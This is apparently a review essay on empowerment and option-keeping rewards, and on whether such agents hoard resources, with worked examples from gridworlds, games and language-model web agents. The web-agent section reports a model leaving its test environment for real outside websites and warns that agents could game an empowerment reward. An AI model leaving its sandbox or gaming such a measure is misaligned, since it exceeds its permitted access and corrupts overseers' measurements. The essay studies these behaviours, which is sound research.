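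The 2005 box map covers only one box, but a two-step count is small enough to extend by hand. Suppose the agent has a pushable box immediately to its east and can see where the box is. It can reach 13 cells in two steps, three of them either with or without moving the box. For example, it can reach the north-east cell by going north and then east, which leaves the box in place, or by going east and then north, which pushes the box one cell. Counting these separately gives 16 outcomes. The table adds more boxes next to the agent, with the second one opposite the first.

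| Boxes next to the agent | Outcomes after two steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 21 | 4.39 |

A fifth box would not add any outcomes, wherever it was. The agent has 25 two-step sequences, but for each of the four moves, waiting before it has the same result as waiting after it, so there are at most 21 distinct outcomes. Boxes that the agent only pushes around therefore eventually stop adding outcomes, as coins do.

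*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the earlier maps as evidence that empowerment attracts an agent to objects it can manipulate. It adds that in a uniform gridworld, empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include such an object. An agent with a short horizon could therefore ignore a box that would attract one with a longer horizon.

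The experiments in that paper gave agents nothing to collect. In one, the agent pushed a cart left or right and observed the angle of a pole hinged to it. Maximising ten-step empowerment kept the pole upright, because an agent can let an upright pole fall to either side but can't raise a fallen one. The other experiments covered sensor evolution and a robot dog that moved its head.

### Building stairs and destroying earth

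*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* is the closest test of what an empowerment-driven agent does with material. Salge, Glackin and Polani put agents in a three-dimensional grid inspired by Minecraft, where each cell is empty or contains either a block of earth or the agent. On each turn, the standard agent can move in one of four directions, interact with one of the six neighbouring cells, do nothing or destroy the block it is carrying. It can carry only one block at a time, which it picks up by interacting with the block and puts down by interacting with an empty cell.

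The standard agent can climb onto a block one level up if the cell above it is free, and it falls when nothing is beneath it. Blocks don't fall, even in mid-air.

The agent looks 15 steps ahead. Its twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion (12¹⁵) sequences of that length, so it samples 1,000 at random from the state each action would lead to. It runs them in an exact model of the world and counts the different locations where they end. It then takes the action with the highest count, breaking ties at random. What the agent is carrying and where the blocks are affect the count only when they change where it can go.

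Salge and colleagues tested the same procedure on agents with three kinds of body. The world was three cells long, three wide and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. Each agent started on top of the earth and acted for 1,000 turns.

The climbing agent usually dug down first, then used the blocks to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. The pit it left also worked as a staircase, so it could move quickly up and down the world. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and then it stayed at the top of the stairs. Because blocks can float, the agent needs only two to get from the original surface to the top layer, one to step onto and another beside the cell above it. More blocks would let it stand in more of the upper cells, but the world has only 72 cells, so its empowerment can never exceed 6.17 bits.

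An agent that could also fly straight up and down did not need stairs. It usually dug down through the middle and destroyed the blocks it took. It often left the corners standing, since removing them would have added too little empowerment to justify moving away from the middle.

The non-climbing agent, which couldn't step up at all, mostly stayed where it was and left the earth alone. If it had dug down, it couldn't have climbed back to the places above. Its empowerment estimate still included places below the surface that it could have dug down to, so being able to dig raised its empowerment even though digging would have lowered it. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which an agent could return.

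The flying agent's behaviour depends partly on how it estimates which cells it can reach. Even before it removes any earth, it could reach the bottom of the middle column in 14 actions. The first layer takes two actions (take the block and move down), and each of the next four takes three (destroy the block, take the next one and move down). A complete count would include the bottom cell from the start, but the agent samples 1,000 random action sequences, which are very unlikely to include one with these actions in the right order. After the agent clears the column, it can get there in five moves, so random sequences reach the cell much more often.

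Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each world would give an agent with a different body. The world that the climbing agent built gave the other two less empowerment, and the space that the flying agent cleared suited the others badly. Although they used the same measure, one agent built with earth and another treated it as an obstacle.

### Carrying a block to build a bridge

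In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two, and the climbing agent started on the smaller side. Lava kills the agent on contact, and a dead agent can't move, so the agent avoids lava without a separate penalty for dying. It usually picked up a block one cell away from the lava, put it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly all the agents built a bridge immediately, and their behaviour became more varied only afterwards.

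Like the agent that fetched a coin and paid it at the gate, this agent picked up a block and then gave it up to reach more places. At each turn it used a 15-step estimate to compare the states it could reach with its next action, without planning the whole bridge. Salge and colleagues think that picking up, carrying and placing the block each increased the estimate.

Random sampling helps explain why. If a random sequence reaches some location with probability p, the probability that at least one of m samples reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Suppose crossing takes a particular chain of five actions, and count only sequences that start with that chain. The probability that at least one of 1,000 samples reaches the far side is then about 0.4 per cent. It rises to 5 per cent once the agent has completed the first action, 44 per cent after the second and 99.9 per cent after the third. An exact 15-step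 count would include the far side from the start, but the sampled count becomes more likely to include it with each action the agent completes.

Sampling also favours places that the agent can reach by many routes. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent can still reach such a place if one route closes. However, sampling may also cause the agent to overlook uses for a block that require a long and exact sequence of actions.

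In a third experiment, the agent had a threat to prepare for: lava that spread from one corner of a world eight cells long and three wide, advancing once every five turns. Early on, each action led to a state with an estimated 55 to 65 reachable locations. That is a difference of less than a quarter of a bit, so random variation in the samples could easily change the agent's choice. The agent moved towards the middle and dug and placed blocks, but the distant lava, which could advance only three times within the 15-step horizon, had little effect on what it did.

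As the lava got closer, an agent most often put down one block and stepped onto it, making a small island. It sometimes built bridges to other blocks, but otherwise it could stay on the island and do nothing. Other agents dug a hole, covered it and excavated tunnels, which gave them more empowerment than an island did. Some stopped the lava by combining dams and trenches. Blocks they had already placed, mostly by chance, could become part of a dam, so the agents sometimes had a useful reserve without having prepared one. No agent died in about 50 trials.

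### Why these agents couldn't hoard blocks

The block world shows that an agent may take material even without a reward for owning it. But the agent can carry only one block, so the results don't show how much it would keep if it had room for more. To dig again, it has to put down or destroy the block it is carrying, so its tendency to get rid of blocks may come from the inventory rule rather than from the reward.

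The agent could still have made a pile on the ground. But it senses only its own location, so a pile adds empowerment only if it changes where the agent can go. Salge and colleagues suggest letting the agent sense the blocks directly around it, which could give it reasons to build a wider variety of structures.

Their evidence is also mostly qualitative. They show representative worlds and typical runs and describe what the agents usually did, but they don't report how many blocks each agent took or how long it kept them. The results show that an agent's body shape changes how it uses material, but they don't measure a tendency to accumulate it.

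An agent that doesn't hoard resources may still destroy them. The flying agent had no use for a stock of earth, but it destroyed material that a climbing agent could have used. An experiment that recorded only the agent's inventory would miss this effect.

### Food and a limited store of energy

The flying agent didn't need blocks, but an agent that runs on energy needs a supply of it to act. Klyubin and colleagues use a predator to explain why the horizon matters for such an agent. Hunting takes time and energy, so it lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but a successful hunt extends its life and so raises its empowerment in the long term. With a short horizon, the predator might count only the loss.

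Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied agents with a store of energy and a different option-keeping reward. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to vary its future actions and states as much as possible. The value of a state is:

V(s) = E[sum over t of γ^t × (α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t))]

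H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's action in its current state, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state after it takes that action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and E is the average over possible futures. In the main food experiment, α was 1 and β was 0, so only variety in actions counted.

This agent is rewarded for varying what it does, whereas empowerment depends on what an agent could do. It chooses actions at random, favoring those that lead to better futures. With nine available actions, it can get up to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of reward per step. A dead agent can only do nothing, so it gets no further reward. The agent therefore has a reason to eat, even though food itself gives it no reward.

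The world has four rooms of 25 cells each, joined by small openings, with a food source in one corner of each room. The agent can move in eight directions or stay still, but it can't choose to move into a wall. Every step uses one unit of energy. In the main experiment, each step that starts at a food source adds ten units, up to a maximum of 100. The agent dies when its energy reaches zero.

In runs of 50,000 steps, the maximum-occupancy agent used its stored energy to travel through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went towards food with little or no variation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a reward-maximising agent that took a random action 45 per cent of the time, a rate at which the two agents survived about equally long. The reward-maximising agent spent most of its time near one food source.

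The main text describes the second agent's reward as food, but the appendix specifies a reward of 1 for each step of survival and a bonus of only 0.00001 for reaching food. The agent's tendency to stay near food could therefore come almost entirely from the survival reward, so this isn't quite a comparison between keeping options open and accumulating food.

### Did the agents eat more than they needed?

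If each feeding step adds ten units, an agent has to spend at least one step in ten at a food source to survive indefinitely. More frequent feeding would waste energy, because the store can't go above 100. Staying at the food source also reduces the variety of the agent's actions. A corner cell allows only four actions, or 2 bits, compared with 3.17 bits in the middle of a room, so an agent with plenty of energy has a reason to leave.

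Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested agents with different storage capacities. Agents with small stores had to keep returning to food, while those with larger stores ate less often and could ignore food most of the time. This is evidence against a tendency to eat as much as possible, although it doesn't establish that the agents ate only the minimum. Because the experimenters set the capacity, the result also doesn't show whether an agent would add storage if it could.

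They also tested an explicit reward for food, which gave the agent 1 for each step at a food source in addition to its reward for varied actions. The agent ate at a high rate when variety had little weight, and much less when variety had a large weight. The food reward continues even when the store is full, so it gives the agent a reason to stay at the food source that the variety reward does not. This is the paper's most direct contrast between valuing a resource for itself and valuing what it makes possible.

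A small change to the variety reward can remove the agent's reason to eat. The original agent sought food because death left it with fewer actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried a version that cancels this difference by subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy. An agent choosing evenly among nine actions then gets 3.17 − 3.17 = 0, the same as a dead agent with one action, which gets 0 − 0 = 0. The agent with this reward died quickly.

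The agent also took more risk for food when it had less energy. In another gridworld, a predator chased the agent, and one visit to the food filled its energy store. The agent preferred to run from the predator when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to reach the food when it was close to starving. If its reward had depended only on how much food it ate, a full store would not by itself have given it a reason to stop eating.

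A simulated four-legged robot behaved similarly in a larger world, where it had to learn its policy with neural networks. It started with 200 units of energy, used one per step and could store up to 400. It went directly to the food at first, then made varied trips away from it. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the small gridworld, but the robot could still store only a limited amount of energy.

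Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent that maximised five-step empowerment in the four rooms. It started with 30 units of energy in the middle of a room. The agent preferred the middle because it could reach many different states from there, but it went to the food source when its energy was low, and it kept alternating between the two places.

An agent that looks five steps ahead can't foresee starvation until it has about five units left in reserve. That was enough warning in this world because food was two diagonal moves from the middle of the room. If the nearest food had been 20 steps away, the agent would have noticed the danger too late. Looking further ahead would give it a reason to eat sooner and keep a larger reserve, but no larger than it could use before its next meal.

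### A proposal and a missing experiment

Anatoly Belikov's research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using limited resources to break up repetitive behaviour. Belikov considers a reward based on how much the agent's actual choices affect the next state. To get this reward the agent has to vary its actions, but it may do so within a small area that contains many states, such as the area around a switch with many settings. An agent that needed energy from elsewhere couldn't stay at the switch forever, so its fixed routine might give way to the cycle of foraging and return that Belikov expects.

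This is only a proposed experiment. The empowerment agent's behavior in the four rooms gives some reason to doubt that energy limits would help much. The limits made that agent leave the middle of the room, but it then alternated between the middle and the food. Belikov's agent might likewise go back and forth between the switch and its energy source, collecting only enough energy for its next visit to the switch.

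A direct test of hoarding needs several horizons and a resource that the agent can store without limit. Researchers could adapt the block world by removing only its inventory limit. On a staircase, the agent needs one action to place each block and another to climb onto it, so it could use at most two carried blocks within a horizon of five steps, seven within 15 steps and 25 within 50 steps. If it collects blocks only to build stairs, its stock should be larger at longer horizons but level off at or below the number for each horizon.

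The sensor would need to vary too. An agent that also observes how many blocks it holds can put down or destroy one per step and see the difference. Over 15 steps, it could have a use for up to 15 blocks, even if they didn't help it reach new places. Keeping many more than 15 would be harder to explain by empowerment alone.

However, a larger stock wouldn't necessarily show that the agent favours accumulation. Once extra blocks no longer increase its reward, the agent may be indifferent to taking another, and its stock could drift upwards if it breaks ties at random. Researchers could check for this by comparing it with an agent that acts at random and another that gets a reward for each block it holds. They could also add a small penalty for taking a block and see whether the agent stops once extra blocks are no longer useful.

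Longer horizons would also require better estimates. There are about 9 × 10⁵³ possible sequences of 50 actions, and Salge and colleagues warn that estimates from a fixed number of samples become less accurate as the number of possible outcomes grows. If an agent with a 50-step horizon stopped at seven blocks, it might have no use for an eighth, or its 1,000 samples might have missed a use for it.

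## Do options and resources come apart in games and language-model agents?

Some game-playing agents could collect more than they could use, unlike the block-carrying agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. They learned to collect because it helped with their task during training, although nobody rewarded them for keeping options open or for owning things.

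### Keys without chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent collects a key by reaching it. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

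The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing that instead of opening the remaining chests.

We can calculate how much each key adds to the agent's options in two small mazes with these proportions, assuming the agent has time to open any chests it has keys for and its sensor shows which chests are open. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits with no keys, 2.81 with one, 4.46 with two and 5.39 with three. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, its empowerment rises to 2, 2.81 and 3 bits with the first three keys. The other three keys add nothing, because the agent can already open every chest.

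*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and defines the mistaken goal as a reward function that gives reward for keys as well as chests. In most levels with three keys and ten chests, the mistaken and intended rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, so one can't tell from good performance there which goal an agent has learned. With ten keys and three chests, the mistaken reward usually favours long detours to collect every key within reach.

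Langosco and colleagues think their agent may have learned to value keys partly because collecting keys succeeds more often than opening chests, which makes it an easier goal to learn. Training also gave the agent little reason to avoid detours. Its discount factor was 0.999, so reaching a chest 20 steps late lowers the chest's value by only about 2 per cent. The agent collected more keys than it needed, but they don't report how many more it usually took.

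This is accumulation without any gain in options, and an agent with an exact empowerment reward would have no reason to do it. But an agent that had to learn its behaviour from an empowerment reward could still do it. Every extra key raises empowerment in the training mazes, so collecting keys would have been a good rule there. If the agent learned that rule without learning why it worked, it would go on collecting keys in mazes where they opened nothing.

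More varied training might prevent this. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. They didn't report the same test for keys and chests. Thorstad also notes that many such examples depend on very simple systems.

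### Shields and trees

An agent can also keep collecting something after it stops being useful, even within a single episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a gridworld with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster, but if it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields are worth no points, and the agent can hold up to ten.

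The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents with short training rarely saw a world without them. In the longer tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though the shields no longer protected them from anything. Once the monsters were gone, the agents with longer training picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

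A surplus key or shield wastes time but leaves the agent's other options alone. In a second gridworld from Shah and colleagues, collecting destroyed the supply. The agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops, on a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees. If there are n trees left, and n is less than ten, a new one appears with probability:

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 per cent with nine trees standing and about 9 per cent with one. With none, it falls to the minimum, r_min, which is one in a million, so an agent that chops the last tree can expect to wait about a million steps for another.

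The agent learned continuously, with no separate test and no way to reset the world. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the world it ran in, and its reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there for a long time. It then learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained. By the end, it seldom chopped a tree unless at least seven were standing, and most copies had between six and nine. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum to zero, the agent permanently wiped out the trees.

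Clearing the grid also removes options. If we ignore the agent's position and assume it has time to chop any of the trees before new ones grow, ten trees give it 1,024 possible combinations to leave standing, or 10 bits of empowerment. With no trees, it has 0 bits. Chopping opens no new options, because the wood earns points but the agent can't use it for anything. If extinction is permanent, an agent that counts everything it could ever reach would avoid chopping the last tree.

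However, the reward for chopping was the same throughout, and the agent that learned to preserve the trees collected more of them in the long run. It deforested the area early on because it had not yet learned that this would reduce its later harvest. An accumulating agent with enough foresight has a reason to protect the supply, so in this world it would behave much like an option-keeping agent. The two would differ over the surplus trees, which only the accumulating agent has a reason to chop.

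### Elements that lead to more elements

Keys and shields stop being useful when there is nothing left to use them on, but in the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, most things a player collects can help make something else. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce something.

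The game doesn't use up elements, so a player who makes lava from fire and earth can keep using all three. A second copy of an element is useless, and a new element never takes an option away. Under these rules, a player who collects elements and a player who keeps options open often want the same thing.

Seeking options and accumulating resources can still favor different choices of which element to make next. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with others. Combining life with clay makes "human", which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes "alien", which leads only to "UFO". Either combination adds one element to the player's stock. Empowerment here is a count of elements, not a channel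 capacity measured in bits.

Brändle and colleagues analysed 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others, a pattern that was almost absent in simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with high empowerment. A recent success on its own made them slightly more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to end with a success.

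Players don't know the full list of combinations in advance, so Brändle and colleagues had to estimate what a player might expect. They represented each element by a word vector, a list of numbers derived from how the word is used in Wikipedia. They trained neural networks to predict whether two elements would combine and what the result would be. With these predictions, they compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen.

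The researchers repeated the analysis in two smaller games with the same hidden structure. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the meaningful names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* replaced them with nonsense words and scrambled images. In the table, a positive coefficient means players favoured combinations with a higher value on that measure. Uncertainty is higher for elements the player has used less.

| Game | People | Average attempts | Average elements found | Empowerment coefficient | Uncertainty coefficient |
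|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Little Alchemy 2* | 29,493 | 158 | 51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| *Tiny Alchemy* | 97 | 466 | 89 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| *Tiny Pixels* | 98 | 159 | 28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Players no longer preferred empowering elements in *Tiny Pixels*, even though the elements led to just as many others as before. The elements had nonsense names, so players couldn't guess which would be useful. The closest parallel among artificial agents is a learned estimate of empowerment that leaves out whatever the agent can't yet predict.

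The main coefficient could overstate how much players valued options, because a combination has to succeed before it can lead to anything. A player who only wanted a bigger collection would also favour combinations that seemed likely to work, and Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model based on success alone described play well. They therefore ran another comparison in which both combinations succeeded or both failed. Players still favoured the more empowering combination, but the coefficient was only 0.08, or 0.06 after allowing for a tendency to reuse recent elements.

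This is evidence that people care about what an element leads to and not just about adding one more. It doesn't show why they care, because a collector who plans ahead would also choose "human" over "alien", since "human" leads to a larger collection later. To separate wanting more options from wanting a larger collection, the game would need elements that open up new actions without adding to the collection, or a rule that made players give up some elements to get others.

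### Counting what players did in Crafter

Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, does have such trade-offs. The player collects raw materials, builds tools and has to manage health, food, water and energy. Making a pickaxe uses up wood but gives the player a new ability, much as the closet agent gave up its coin to enter the hall.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had adults and children play a game for up to 20 minutes without telling them its goal or showing them a score. They compared these players with agents that acted at random and with reinforcement-learning agents trained for a million steps, 13 for each kind of reward. One reward was for visiting a variety of states, another for novelty and the third for progress in the game. None of the agents had an empowerment reward, so the study measures how empowerment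 relates to play rather than what an empowerment reward would cause.

They calculated empowerment from each player's experience. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, then used these frequencies to calculate the capacity over one step. They treated all outcomes of an action as equally likely if the player had never tried it. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the inventory and any increase in health or the other levels. They left out ordinary movement, so walking into an open field didn't count as gaining options.

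Adults had higher total empowerment than the children or any of the agents. Among both adults and children, those with higher empowerment tended to score higher on exploration measures based on in-game achievements. The variety of states visited was similarly related to these scores, but the amount of new information gained was not. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising at a steady rate.

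Lidayan and colleagues added up the empowerment of all the states in a player's experience, so that total can rise steadily as the player enters more states, even if the later ones are no more empowered. A player with two pieces of wood is in a different state from one with three. A player who gathers nine pieces one at a time passes through ten inventories, each of which can add to the total, even if the last few pieces make nothing new possible.

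This total can therefore reward stockpiling where ordinary empowerment would not. It also makes the correlation with achievements less surprising, because players who make progress collect and build more, and so pass through more inventories. Comparing the average empowerment per state with and without inventory amounts would show how much of the result depends on players' control over the game.

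Because the measure covers only one step, wood saved for later adds to the current state's empowerment only if it changes what the player's next action can do. Lidayan and colleagues chose a single step because most meaningful changes in Crafter take only one action. This is reasonable for studying interactions, but it leaves out most of the reason to hold materials in reserve.

### Estimating empowerment from text

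Language-model agents act by writing text, such as a command to a web browser, and read a description of the result. Counting states breaks down here, because the same situation can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two outcomes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator called EELMA to deal with this. It measures what they call effective empowerment:

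effective empowerment = average over visited states s of I(A; S* | s)

A is the agent's next action and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with larger numbers less likely. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure uses the choices the agent actually makes, so it depends on the agent's competence and habits as well as its available options.

Over one step, the closet agent with one coin has an ordinary empowerment of 1 bit. Its effective empowerment is also 1 bit only if it goes through the gate half the time. Effective empowerment drops to 0.47 bits if the agent goes through one time in ten, and to zero if it always goes through. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so the agents took different actions from the same state.

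To get the estimate, they first turn each piece of text into a vector, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. They then train two scores to pick out the observation that really followed from a set that also includes observations from other runs. One score uses the current observation o and the action a, and the other uses only the current observation. The estimate is the average difference between them:

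estimate = average of [score(o, a; o*) − score(o; o*)]

The difference approximates the logarithm of P(o*|o, a)/P(o*|o), where o* is the later observation. This ratio is how much more likely o* becomes once the action is known. If knowing the action doubles the probability of o*, that case contributes 1 bit.

Song and colleagues checked the empowerment estimates in text versions of a five-by-five gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. These worlds were small enough that they could also calculate empowerment directly from counts, and the rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very low empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one shut in by boxes it could move had the most. This matches what Klyubin and colleagues found for pushable boxes.

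The method gave mixed results when descriptions were paraphrased. In the gridworld, its typical error for a state was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for direct counting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were 0.127 and 0.438 bits respectively, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average was 0.295. The two Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile, so the method's robustness to wording is better established for the gridworld.

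### Does higher empowerment mean more success?

Song and colleagues argue that empowerment should rise with an agent's average success across many goals. They adapt a proof that empowerment gives a lower limit on average reward, but the proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states. The power-seeking theorems rely heavily on a similar assumption, and it is just as questionable here, since few users of a web browser care equally about every page.

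The agents' results often fitted the prediction. When the agents weren't told to reason step by step, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Their performance also fell. The researchers then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

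Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the copy of Reddit but had high empowerment. In about 40 per cent of its runs there, it left the test environment for outside websites, often the real Reddit. Those sites gave it more places to go, which raised the empowerment estimate, but it couldn't complete its task on them.

In the airline customer-service tasks, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and more success. In the retail tasks, where the models completed only 3 to 7 per cent, smaller models had more empowerment because they made up many kinds of invalid command, and each kind returned a different error message. The messages were predictable from the action, so they counted as control over the future, even though the model had achieved nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard has the same problem, since its settings add bits of empowerment but don't help with any goal.

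These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The failures still matter because they come from the measure itself. A more capable agent could also raise its estimated empowerment by producing varied but useless results.

### What a password adds

Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in to gain access. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

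Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 bits for valid ones and −0.112 for invalid ones. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues attribute this to a valid username giving no access without the right password, but the small sample of 22 invalid usernames may explain it just as well.

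A password is more like a reusable key than like money, because a second copy opens nothing new. So the experiment shows that access can raise an option measure, but it doesn't test whether accumulating more of a resource would keep raising it. A better test would give the agent several accounts, some that open new pages and others that duplicate the first. If the estimate tracks options, it should rise when an account opens new pages and stay level when an account is a duplicate.

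The score for an action measures how much the action changes the likely future, not how much access the agent has afterwards. Suppose an agent on a login page chooses equally often between logging in and permanently locking the account, and the two lead to entirely different pages. Each action gets 1 bit, although only logging in gives the agent more to do. Song and colleagues suggest using the estimator to flag influential actions for monitoring, which is a suitable use. They also say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

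In this case the agent needed to log in to do its assigned tasks, and the standard instructions for these web agents include the address of a page with credentials. Song and colleagues measured how existing models behaved and didn't train them to maximise empowerment, so we can't tell from the logins what an option-keeping reward would lead an agent to do.

If a language-model agent obtains money or computing power while working on a task, for example by renting a server to finish sooner, that supports Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for many goals. It would be evidence about option-keeping rewards only if somebody had trained the agent with such a reward and compared it with a similar agent that had the same task but no such reward.

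Song and colleagues propose using their empowerment estimate as a training reward in future work, but warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely. The Qwen results suggest that an agent might do this by logging in to more sites, but also by wandering around external websites or sending invalid commands to get different error messages. The last two wouldn't require it to accumulate anything.

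## What happens when others need the same resources?

Most of the agents so far had the coins, blocks and keys to themselves. An option-keeping agent with no step limit can leave such things where they are, because it can always come back for them. If another agent wants them too, leaving them is risky, as it was with the coin that might vanish. A rival differs from decay in that it can also get in the agent's way, and the agent can gain by depriving it of something.

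### One coin, two agents

Suppose a coin lies between two agents, A and B. A can reach for the coin or leave it, and afterwards its sensor detects only whether A has the coin. If both agents reach, each gets the coin half the time. The table shows A's empowerment over one step.

| What B does | Chance that A gets the coin if it reaches | A's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches | 1 | 1 bit |
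| Reaches half the time, at random | 0.75 | 0.56 bits |
| Always reaches | 0.5 | 0.32 bits |
| Already has the coin | 0 | 0 bits |

If A already has the coin and can keep it or drop it, A has the full bit of empowerment whatever B does, as long as B can't take the coin by force. So A has a reason to pick it up before B does.

Part of A's loss comes from not knowing what B will do, so a predictable rival reduces A's empowerment less than an erratic one that takes just as much. If B reaches half the time, A's empowerment averages 0.66 bits when A can see B's choice before making its own, and 0.56 bits when it can't.

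Rivalry can also make a spare coin useful. Suppose A is in the closet with the one coin it needs for the gate. A looks one move ahead and counts only locations, so a second coin adds nothing to its empowerment while it is alone. But if B could use that coin to enter the hall by another gate, B would then block A's way at random half the time, because two agents can't share a cell. A's empowerment would drop from 1 bit to 0.32. Taking the second coin prevents that loss of 0.68 bits, even though A has nothing to buy with it. The number of coins useful to A therefore depends on how many rivals could use them, as well as on what A could do with them.

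### Another agent as noise

The Gaussian channel can include a rival too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own sensor and everyone else's actions as noise on that signal. With one motor per agent, the capacity becomes:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/(N + J))

As before, P is the agent's signal power and N is the ordinary noise. J is the power of the other agent's signal at the first agent's sensor. An agent with P = 15 and N = 1 has 2 bits of empowerment when it is alone. If another agent adds interference of J = 4, this falls to 1 bit.

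An agent in this position values unclaimed energy slightly less than it would if it were alone. Fifteen more units add 0.40 bits to its empowerment when the rival is there, compared with 0.48 when it is alone. But if the rival uses 15 units of its own energy to interfere and the agent takes them, the agent's power doubles and the interference disappears. The agent's empowerment then rises from 1 bit to 2.48, more than three times the gain from finding the same energy elsewhere. Even destroying the rival's energy without using any of it would add a full bit.

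Both agents have this incentive, and they can waste a lot of energy acting on it. If only one gets five times as much energy, its empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 and the other's drops to 0.39. If both get five times as much, each ends up with only 1.10 bits.

The experiments in *Multi-Agent Empowerment* show some of this rivalry, although they had no resources to collect. In one, two pendulums each had a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined their tips. Each agent sensed its own pendulum's angle. The agents repeatedly adjusted how they spread their effort until they reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its own allocation alone. Each then chose its next action as if the other would do nothing.

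When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker agent back. When the motors were similar in strength, both agents could end up upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had when the motors were unequal. A stronger motor was therefore valuable partly because it held the other agent down. But the experimenters set the strength of each motor, and neither agent could acquire a stronger one.

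The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock lined up and they lost most of their control over their own headings. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and average empowerment stayed much higher. This experiment also had nothing for the agents to own, and they kept their freedom to turn without depriving one another.

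### Three agents and one supply of food

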